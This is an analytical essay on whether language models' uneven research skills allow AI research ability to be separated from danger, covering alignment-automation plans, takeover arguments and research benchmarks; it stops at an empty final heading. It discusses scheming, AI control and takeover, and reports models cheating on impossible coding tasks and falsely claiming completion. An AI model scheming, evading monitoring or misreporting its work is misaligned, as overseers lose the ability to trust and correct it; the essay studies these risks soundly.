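# Uneven research skills in language models and whether research ability can be separated from danger

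## The claim and the terms it needs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's coding agents (language models that write and run code for researchers) succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs. They succeeded at 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

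A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Developers now connect these models to tools that let them do work on a computer. Their skills are uneven, or "jagged", meaning that a model can be far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that people find no harder. Some people see this as hopeful for safety, because a model might be brilliant at research while staying poor at whatever a catastrophe would take.

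Separating research ability from danger would most help people who hope to use AI for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what their developers and users intend. OpenAI is among them. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher and included alignment research among the jobs such a system could do. It also conceded that safety work may not keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Under this plan, the system has to be safe to run before it has done the research needed to make it safe. A system without the skills to do serious harm would avoid much of this problem, since people would have less need to trust its motives. Without such a system, developers have to rely on containment, monitoring and whatever alignment methods they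 already have.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation predates the term "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the observation to Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception. They see the same unevenness in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

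The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The working paper appeared in September 2023, and Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates its formal publication to March 2026. On tasks within the model's reach, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those who didn't. Outside its reach, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used "jagged frontier" to mean that AI assistance improves some tasks and worsens others within one workflow, although the tasks seem about equally difficult. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a diagram of this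 idea by Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study. In the diagram, tasks of similar difficulty for people lie along a dashed line, and the limit of what the model can do crosses back and forth over that line.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularized the related phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated in the human brain and improve together from birth to adulthood. If that correlation fails in models, a model could be good at research without being good at breaking into networks. But Karpathy also wrote of the models' successes and failures that "it's not always obvious which is which", and nobody can rely on a failure as a safeguard without knowing which tasks it affects.

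Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people. People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a whole population and count it as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones, even if it is better or worse than people across the board. The result depends on which population is chosen, because a model can be weaker than expert programmers and still much stronger than the average adult. Knowing that a model is jagged is also not enough to know where its valleys are. It could be jagged because it is bad at reading clocks, which would be no reason to think it less dangerous.

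### The parts of research

Research ability covers choosing questions, reading the literature, designing and running experiments, writing code, analysing results and judging them. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a finer list for AI research. It divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and those into more than sixty tasks. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping a deployed model available to its users. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.

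Epoch AI splits a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its pieces at very different times, and splits especially finely where a task calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. It also rates automation from 0 to 5. At 2, AI gives meaningful help while a person leads most of the work; at 3, it does large chunks of the work under close direction; at 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The scale is useful here because "useful for research" could mean any of these levels, and a model at 2 supports a much weaker claim than a model at 5. Epoch AI cautions that future systems might make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

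A verifiable task is one whose success a computer can check automatically, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Developers can train models heavily on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. Toner gives this as one reason models have improved so quickly at mathematics and coding. Business strategy has no comparable signal, because nobody learns for years whether a decision was right. Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing or believing when no automatic check exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) criticizes tests built on narrow, verifiable tasks for leaving out open-ended research altogether. A model can therefore score well on those tests whether its research judgment is good or very bad.

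Much of the debate also depends on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds about four times in five at tasks that would take such a person an hour, though the model may need only minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known chart of this measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks a machine can score tend to be tidier than real work. Epoch AI has a similar worry, and contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. A time horizon is therefore only partial evidence of long-horizon autonomy, which means carrying out a task of many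 hours or days without human help, including noticing and correcting one's own errors.

### Four kinds of danger

A dangerous capability is a skill that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a useful test: an impressive skill becomes dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Four things can go wrong, and how well the hopeful inference holds depends on which one is at issue.

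The most familiar danger is help to a malicious user. CSIS compares what such a user needs to the rungs of a ladder, some already in place (money, expertise, equipment) and others supplied by AI. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone who has no centrifuges, but it could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry far more, because that state already has more of the rungs.

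The model may also take harmful action itself without being asked, by breaking into systems or operating without authorization. In this case it has to supply more of the necessary skills. It must also be disposed to act against its operators' wishes, which depends on its alignment rather than its skill. CSIS points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous, and that a disobedient one can be too weak to do much damage.

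Faster AI development differs from the other dangers on the list because the research ability is itself the source of the danger. OpenAI uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI speeding up the development of later AI, and the worry is that systems would improve faster than people could learn to control them. People disagree about how much of this to expect. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says models could speed up progress on narrow, verifiable tasks such as improving efficiency, but that this probably won't lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

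A model can cause harm without any dangerous skill if its safety research is wrong and nobody notices. Suppose it produces a plausible but mistaken study in which some training method appears to remove deception, and a developer relies on it. The harm comes from the model's uneven skills, since it produces fluent, finished-looking work but has poor judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. People may also miss such mistakes, as the 2023 consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it on work beyond the model's abilities. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives another example of harmful unevenness, a model that explains bioweapons well but is bad at judging the intentions of the person asking.

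Developers handle some of these dangers with danger thresholds, which are capability levels in a developer's safety framework at which it requires stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its framework, and it confined work with that model to higher-security research environments. A model is below a threshold when its developer has not found a particular skill at a particular level, so a threshold for cyber skill does not address mistaken safety research.

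### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning from unevenness to safety runs as follows.

1. The skills of language models are uneven.
2. The strong skills are the ones that research needs.
3. The weak skills are ones that serious harm needs.
4. The gaps stay open as models improve, or developers can hold them open.
5. Research ability and danger can therefore be separated.

The third step can hold even if a model lacks only one of the skills a harm requires. Many harms take a chain of actions, and Coey treats the chance of completing a chain as the product of the chances at each link. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine links and 5% of the time at the tenth, it completes the chain less than 5% of the time. But Coey also expects people to build new chains using only tasks AI is good at, so a weak link protects against a harm only if no other chain leads to it.

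Research also depends on a chain of skills, and this is where the inference is weakest. Let R be the set of skills that research requires and D the set that a particular harm requires. A model that can do the research but not the harm has every skill in R but lacks at least one in D, so the missing skill must be in D but not in R. Unevenness alone does not guarantee that such a skill exists. For example, a model that loses track of its task after a few hours would struggle with both a long network intrusion and a long research project.

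People can ease the problem by doing the parts of research that the model does badly, so that R includes only what they leave to the model. A malicious user can shrink D in the same way. The answer also depends on the type of harm. Biological weapons require materials and laboratory work that a model cannot supply as text, whereas CSIS notes that cyber operations happen entirely online and that training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. The third step therefore looks more plausible for biology than for hacking, where causing harm requires much the same skills as ordinary software research.

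Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Tests of research skill, and laboratories' records of how their staff use agents, show whether skills are uneven and whether the strong ones are those that research needs. Tests of dangerous capability and incident reports show whether the strong skills are those needed to cause harm, and incident reports have the advantage of describing events that were not set up as tests. Theoretical arguments bear on how far R and D overlap, and trends over time bear on whether the gaps last. Statistics across many models and attempts to remove a single skill come closest to testing the conclusion directly. The statistics can show whether research ability and dangerous capability vary together, and the removal attempts can show whether one remains when the other is lost.

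### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that some current model is useful for research while staying below danger thresholds. One example is enough to establish it, if someone has measured both usefulness and danger on the same model with the same tools. It would be false if every model that gave researchers real help had also crossed a threshold. The claim depends heavily on how much help counts as useful, since even a pocket calculator helps with research without being dangerous. It also needs a date, because a new model or a better way of using an old one can overturn it.

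According to the middle version, models will be able to automate safety research early enough before they become seriously dangerous to leave a usable period. Supporting this claim would require models that carry out most research tasks from end to end, including choosing questions and judging results, while their dangerous capabilities remain clearly behind. A model that reached a severe danger threshold while people were still choosing the questions and judging the results would count heavily against it. So would a gap of a few weeks, which is too short for anyone to do the research and act on it. A system able to automate safety research could probably also automate much other AI research, and developers who used it that way would shorten the period.

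The strong version of the claim is that research ability can keep growing without dangerous capability growing with it. Supporting it would take either models whose research ability rises across several generations while their dangerous capability stays flat, or a method that removes dangerous skills, leaves research ability intact and keeps working as models improve. A single harmless research model or a long usable period is not evidence for it. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that explains most of the differences between models across many tests. Evidence of one would count against the strong version if both research tests and danger tests depended strongly on it. If danger includes faster AI development, the strong version fails almost by definition for a general AI researcher, so its defenders have to confine it to other harms or to research that does little to speed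 up AI.

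## Theoretical arguments about what research and harm each require

Research ability can be separated from danger only if serious harm depends on some skill that safety research doesn't need. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes and rejects a plan in which developers build an AI with at least expert ability in AI research, use it to solve the alignment problem and only then deploy a safe general AI. The plan's premise is that AI research is a narrower task than everything a general AI would have to do. This seems right, but the skills that such a researcher lacks may be ones, like reading clocks, that have little to do with causing harm.

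### Why useful research might come before danger

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a target well short of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He wants an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", and thinks it would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. People could then use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

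Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct it, could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point, for example to build stronger AIs that shared its goals. If he is right, taking control requires the skills for alignment research, so those skills can't arrive later than this danger, though both could arrive in the same model. The argument therefore allows for a useful period when models can do the research but can't yet take control, without showing that there will be one. Carlsmith says it matters a lot how early the research ability comes.

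Carlsmith thinks that whether people could trust research done by AIs depends on how they can check it. The easiest to check is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where people look at whether a score improved. Ordinary science is harder, but researchers have a good record of evaluating experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, is the hardest, because people can do little except think about the answer, and they often still disagree. Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part first. AIs could then do a lot of work on ways to check the conceptual part, such as tests for deception and tools for looking inside models.

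Carlsmith also asks whether a good AI researcher would be inclined to cause harm. He worries about scheming, in which an AI covertly works towards its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Scheming requires an AI that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals, and Carlsmith doubts that alignment research requires all of these. The field has a long-term goal, but an AI analysing one experiment need not share it. An AI studying the inner workings of a model might also need to know little about the company running it. The argument is weaker for whole projects, since an agent that works alone for days has to plan and to know what computers, data and permissions it can use.

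Carlsmith accepts that alignment research involves more dangerous topics than narrower sciences do, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. He replies that developers already train leading models on internet text that covers these topics, so the research adds only a little risk. This is a reasonable defence of using such models for alignment research, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the model wouldn't know how to do harm.

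### Help from agents without good ideas

Agents might speed up safety work greatly even if they never had a good research idea. People could choose the questions and write detailed proposals, and agents could write the code, run the experiments and produce test cases. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, for example, try to improve a score that people chose. Some safety work also benefits from quantity. Researchers who design safeguards against sabotage can learn from large numbers of mediocre attacks, including ones that would fool only an amateur.

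Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much this kind of help can speed up a project. If agents make a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, for example, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster, because people would still have to do the other 20%.

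A 3.6-fold speed-up would still be very valuable, and it would support the weak version of the claim if the agents stayed below danger thresholds. But the agents would need the coding and computer skills that research shares with hacking.

### Handing over at the lowest capability that works

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), written by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a more ambitious plan, which it calls deference. AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that if people are going to defer, they should defer only to AIs slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy.

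The AIs would need an unusual combination of skills. They would have to be able to automate AI research, but also be good at solving messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety failures and making decisions with little feedback. Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable target is AIs that compete with top human experts in safety research and judgment. They would not have to be superhuman at every task, because strengths could make up for weaknesses. Some strengths could be extreme, such as an ability to prove theorems for a mathematical approach to safety.

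The aim is to make AIs capable of fully automating safety work sooner, relative to when they reach more dangerous milestones. AIs could take over before they can fully automate safety work, though Redwood Research considers this unlikely. Handing over safety work earlier would also let people use AIs that are less able to reason in ways nobody can observe, an ability that makes hidden misalignment more likely. It would give the AIs more time to work before outside risks arrive, such as a reckless competitor's system.

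This argument supports the middle version of the claim, and it depends on alignment rather than harmlessness. Redwood Research says people would be in trouble if they deferred fully to AIs that turned out to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that somebody has already dealt with scheming. They also see huge risks in deferring in a hurry and would much rather have more time.

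At least one skill the AIs need for research is plainly dangerous. They would have to carry out projects equivalent to years or decades of work by a large company, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of copies working together. Redwood Research acknowledges that this ability is highly relevant to whether AI can take over. It also doubts that people could do much to improve the ability ahead of time without speeding up AI development. Research and harm therefore both require long-horizon autonomy, which leaves fewer skills that the AIs would need for harm but not for research.

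Learning could cause a similar problem. If deference requires AIs that learn from as few examples as the best human experts do, those AIs could soon become very superhuman, because they could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident, and they say they have no particular solution if it does.

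The period between automating safety research and facing worse danger might not have to be long. Redwood Research tentatively estimates an over 90% chance that a well-prepared group of AIs could manage the risks with a small or moderate lead of perhaps a month. AIs could do a lot in a month if they worked many times faster than people. But people would need at least a few months before the handover to make it safe, so counting only the time after it would be misleading.

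### Too weak to rebel

Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argues that no useful middle ground exists. In his view, an AI that outperformed top experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy would already be extremely capable, and might be able to take over the world given the speed and number of copies that language models allow. He doubts that weaker AIs could make meaningful progress on alignment. Even if a suitable level of capability existed, he thinks developers would struggle to hit it with current methods and would probably overshoot.

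Rogero also argues that such an AI would discover its own misalignment. Human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, so an AI that follows them well has to be good at reconciling competing goals. It could apply that skill to its own goals, especially if its job were to spend the equivalent of years thinking about AIs' motives.

The first of two replies is that people may be able to use a misaligned AI even if it knows its own motives. According to Carlsmith, people would have to check the work well enough to catch sabotage, get the AI to do its best, and close off other options such as escape or manipulation. He finds this approach frightening and would use it only temporarily. It is also more promising for experiments than for conceptual work, since people are better at checking experiments.

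The second reply is that the AI may not want to rebel. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers, at least if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025. He thought those models were very unlikely to be scheming. Rogero considers current models badly misaligned and sees no method for giving an AI specific goals. Part of this dispute is about what counts as aligned. Redwood Research wants AIs that accept correction and try to do the intended work, which is a weaker requirement than fully sharing human values.

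Control (safeguards meant to hold even against a misaligned AI) is a way to get partial help from an AI that people don't trust, while alignment would give them a reason to trust an AI that could do great harm. Neither reply shows that an AI able to take over all safety research would be too weak to rebel. Rogero's objection to full automation therefore mostly stands as a claim about ability, but his claim that weaker AIs can't help much remains open.

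That claim depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it mostly takes a large amount of competent work, agents can help long before they match the best researchers. If it takes a few ideas that no living researcher could have, perhaps only AIs beyond human level can provide the help that matters, and the middle ground shrinks or disappears. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and progress on the easier parts of alignment is weak evidence about the hardest ones.

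### The same bottlenecks on both sides

Improving the skills that AI agents lack for safety research may also speed up AI development. A critic of such efforts pointed out in 2026 that agents are bad at alignment research because they judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The same weaknesses hold back AI research in general, so removing them would leave less time for slower work, such as negotiating a pause or building ways to verify one.

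Redwood Research proposes concentrating on skills that AI companies would otherwise neglect, such as philosophy and wisdom. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate AI research and can often test small improvements in isolation, so they may automate it without AIs that are better at philosophy. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that making AIs more useful in general would accelerate AI progress, so they put little emphasis on doing that.

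The critic agrees that philosophy is less useful for AI development than for alignment, but doubts that anyone can make models better at philosophy without also improving their other skills. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking models to think step by step, a seemingly small change to a prompt, worked across many subjects and helped lead to models trained to reason at length. A convincing example of a narrow skill improving without a general method would count against this objection.

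Carlsmith also replies that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers would add little, and that safety researchers can prepare to use AI labour as it becomes available without making it available sooner. The first point seems weaker to me than the second, because if outsiders can make a real difference to conceptual reasoning, and AI development needs it too, then they would presumably make a real difference to AI development as well.

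Better reasoning may also leave the main obstacle in place, which is that people have to trust an AI's motives before they give it research they can't check. Today's models still flatter users and sometimes mislead them, so the critic would rather work on alignment directly. The shared bottlenecks are a more basic problem for the strong version of the claim, because they suggest that research judgment can't improve much without making AI more capable in general.

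### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up all research, the order in which fields benefit could determine how long the useful period lasts. One forecast compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able or cheaper to run. It predicts that most of the capabilities areas will be first to reach a tenfold speed-up, or ten years of progress in one year.

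The forecaster gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgment with ratings by three AI models, and then took a weighted average. Higher scores mean that AI can speed up the area more easily. Averaging the scores within each group gives these figures:

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
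| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.5** |

Capabilities research leads mainly because researchers can usually measure whether a change worked. Safety research has an advantage of almost the same size, because extra workers help less in a field short of computing power. Much of the remaining difference comes from insight, incentives and scheming. Capabilities research still leads without the scheming factor, and the weight on computing power would have to more than double to reverse the result.

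The order isn't the same for every area. Work on AI control and on tests for dangerous capabilities scores higher than work on improving pretraining methods, which needs enormous computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas, at 4.0, because it depends heavily on insight and offers very little feedback.

These estimates rest on about a week's work and on weights that the forecaster considers very uncertain, so they are less precise than their decimal places suggest. A good objection is that once agents can do most week-long tasks, developers will need week-long tests to see whether a new model is better, which may slow progress on capabilities. Many areas of safety research could continue with shorter tests. The forecaster accepted that the objector might know more about this, but still regarded feedback as the main reason to expect capabilities to go first.

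If the forecast is even roughly right, it counts against the middle version. Faster capabilities research would bring dangerous models sooner, while alignment theory, where people most need help, was still moving slowly. The forecast doesn't rule out a useful period, since work on control and dangerous-capability tests might speed up early enough to matter.

### When research automation is itself the threshold

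Some developers' safety frameworks treat automating AI research as a danger in itself, because it could lead to recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith worries in particular that this would happen while safety still depended on slow and scarce human researchers.

If a framework treats the ability to automate AI research as a danger threshold, then by definition that ability cannot be separated from danger. The AI that Redwood Research wants would cross this threshold, because the ability to automate AI research is part of its desired profile.

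This follows from how people define the threshold and doesn't show whether the model can break into networks. It also applies only at the level the framework names. An agent that gives researchers meaningful help while they lead the work can stay well below a threshold for full automation, so the weak version of the claim still holds. A specialist that only does safety research might also stay below the threshold, if its skills didn't carry over to AI development. But much of safety research is training models, running experiments on them and fixing the code, and it would be hard to keep an agent that is good at these tasks out of ordinary AI development.

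### Bad safety research without bad intentions

Weak judgment can also cause harm directly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a research programme that ends with people deploying a misaligned system, even though the AIs working on it are not scheming. They imagine a sequence of AIs in which each one helps to decide whether its successor is safe. The programme's final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming.

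Producing this estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging the answers. One such task is deciding how well test results predict whether a powerful AI would take over if given the chance. People can't safely give it that chance, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

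Another is combining evidence whose errors are related. Suppose that ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance is 20%. An assessment that treats the errors as independent could therefore be badly overconfident even if every study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

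Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes could be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AIs make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.
- Copies of one model share data and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
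- AIs can produce more research than people have time to review properly.
- Later work may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Current models sometimes misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those failures are fairly easy to catch because the testers know that the tasks are impossible. The tests don't measure how often reviewers would miss a subtle error in alignment research. The claim that AI-written research will contain more hidden errors than human research rests on argument, and nobody has yet measured it for the kind of programme the paper describes.

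Carlsmith offers some reasons for hope. Companies have a commercial reason to solve similar problems in checking AI work in other fields, and experimental alignment research is easier to check than philosophy. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even seemingly simple experiments involve many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous result. Repeated experiments usually correct mistakes in science, but a mistake in alignment research could go unnoticed until a dangerous AI is released.

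They see two ways to train AIs for these tasks. Developers can train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but then they need a way to know that it has. Or they can use scalable oversight, which usually means splitting a hard question into easier ones that people can judge. Existing methods for combining the answers don't handle related errors well, and some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments.

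Poor judgment might make a model worse at planning an attack, but it could still harm people who depend on the model's safety research. Redwood Research estimates that, on the default path, somewhat more of the risk from deferring to AIs comes from AIs that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from AIs that scheme.

### An illustrative calculation

A model can be a poor independent researcher and still be dangerous when a person does the stages it is bad at. As a hypothetical example, suppose a research project has eight stages. An agent succeeds 90% of the time at six of them and 30% of the time at the other two, choosing the question and judging the result. If the stages are independent, the agent completes the whole project with probability 0.9⁶ × 0.3², or about 5%. If a person does the two weak stages perfectly, the probability rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

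Suppose the same agent has a 3% chance of succeeding at a harmful act, such as breaking into a particular kind of network. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. So the agent is very likely to cause harm if it can keep trying, even though it is useless for most research without human help.

Repetition helps research as well. An agent that tried 100 such projects would complete about five on average, and almost certainly at least one. But someone would have to find those five among 95 failures, and the agent judges results badly. If reviewers accepted every sound project and one in five flawed ones, about 80% of the accepted projects would be flawed. If a person did the two weak stages, about 15% would be. A successful break-in is much easier to recognize, because the attacker gets access.

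The example is in some respects unfair to the hopeful side. Harm may also require many linked stages, and a 3% chance of completing the whole act may be far too high. Suppose an attack also has eight stages, six with a 90% chance of success and two with only a 3% chance. Each attempt then has about a 0.05% chance of success, and 100 attempts have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the two weak stages instead had a 30% chance, as in the research project, that figure would rise to about 99%. The protection therefore comes from the very weak stages rather than the number of stages, and a malicious person could remove it by doing the weak stages themselves, as the researcher did.

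The attempts may not be independent either. If the agent fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail the same way every time. In the extreme case, where all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of harm stays at 3%.

Defenders may also notice a failed attempt and stop the agent. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the overall chance of success falls from 95% to about 24%, and if each has a 50% chance, it falls to about 6%. Monitoring can therefore greatly reduce an unreliable attacker's chance of success if the attempts come one after another. Agents working in parallel, as hundreds did in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, could make many attempts before anyone responded to the first.

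## Tests of research skill, from exam questions to whole projects

Language models score highest on questions with one short answer, and their scores drop as a test gets closer to real research. GPQA, for example, is a multiple-choice science test that PhD experts wrote. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the test came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

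### From exam questions to replicating papers

OpenAI launched FrontierScience, meant as a harder test, on 16 December 2025, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. For the Olympiad half, former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote new problems whose answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. For the Research half, 45 scientists wrote problems that a PhD researcher might meet during a project and need at least three to five hours to solve. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad half and 25% on the Research half.

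Part of this drop may come from how OpenAI graded the test. A second model marks each Research answer out of ten, and any answer below seven fails, so a mostly correct answer can score nothing. The question writers also threw out or rewrote problems that OpenAI's own models handled well, which lowers scores in both halves. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well scientists would do, so we can't tell whether 25% is far below a specialist's score. In other respects the test is easier than research, because the model never has to choose the question or work in a laboratory.

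GPT-5.2's Research score rose from 18% at its lowest thinking setting to 25% at its highest. The older GPT-5 also scored 25%, so newer models didn't always do better. All of these models date from 2025, and their scores may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, covers tests that are closer to scientists' daily work. R&D World gives its figures for two of them. On ReplicationBench, where agents try to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, the best systems scored below 20%. On PaperArena, where agents use tools to answer questions about scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8% and PhD experts scored 83.5%. PaperArena is better evidence of a gap between models and experts than FrontierScience because it includes human scores. The survey also found that leading systems beat human chemists on average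 on ChemBench, a test of chemistry questions, so a model can outperform experts on one scientific test and score well below them on another.

One reason for low scores on whole projects is that a project has several parts. *EXP-Bench* tested agents on 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. The agents scored 20–35% on single parts of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but completed only 0.5% of experiments in full. If an experiment has four parts and an agent succeeds at each one independently 20% to 35% of the time, it will complete 0.2% to 1.5% of experiments. The 0.5% result is therefore about what one would expect even if agents had no special weakness at long projects. For the same reason, fairly modest improvements in each part could raise the total a lot. At 90% per part, the agent would complete about 66% of experiments.

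EXP-Bench tested agents from 2025, and agents have since become much better at the engineering. Researchers at Princeton found in 2026 that leading models could reproduce published research far better than those of two years earlier. Agents have also beaten experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where a computer can measure every attempt.

### Two unpublished questions

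Blind peer review can test the open-ended work that automatic scoring leaves out, and AI-written papers have passed it. But reviewers' decisions vary widely. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice given the same papers to two committees, and the results suggest a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

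In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. This meant that the agent couldn't look up the answer and that the reviewer had already spent months on the same problem.

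One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). This is itself an alignment question, because a model's personality can affect whether it cheats or takes unauthorized actions. The other question was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Without being given the right answers, the alarm should sound when new data makes the model less accurate and stay quiet when the data changes harmlessly.

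Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a general program that gives a model tools and lets it work in a loop. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra money for computing, and open access to the web. Each could send drafts to another copy of the model acting as a referee and to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research.

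The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, although nine of eleven colleagues who answered a question about likely failures before the study had expected that to happen.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personality a 2 and the one on the alarm a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand. It had also trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make its control look better than it was. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that none would. Viet Nguyen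 of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so coming up with ideas was apparently not the main difficulty. Africa was also interested in a finding that training a model to write in a misaligned style didn't make it take misaligned actions.

### What the logs showed

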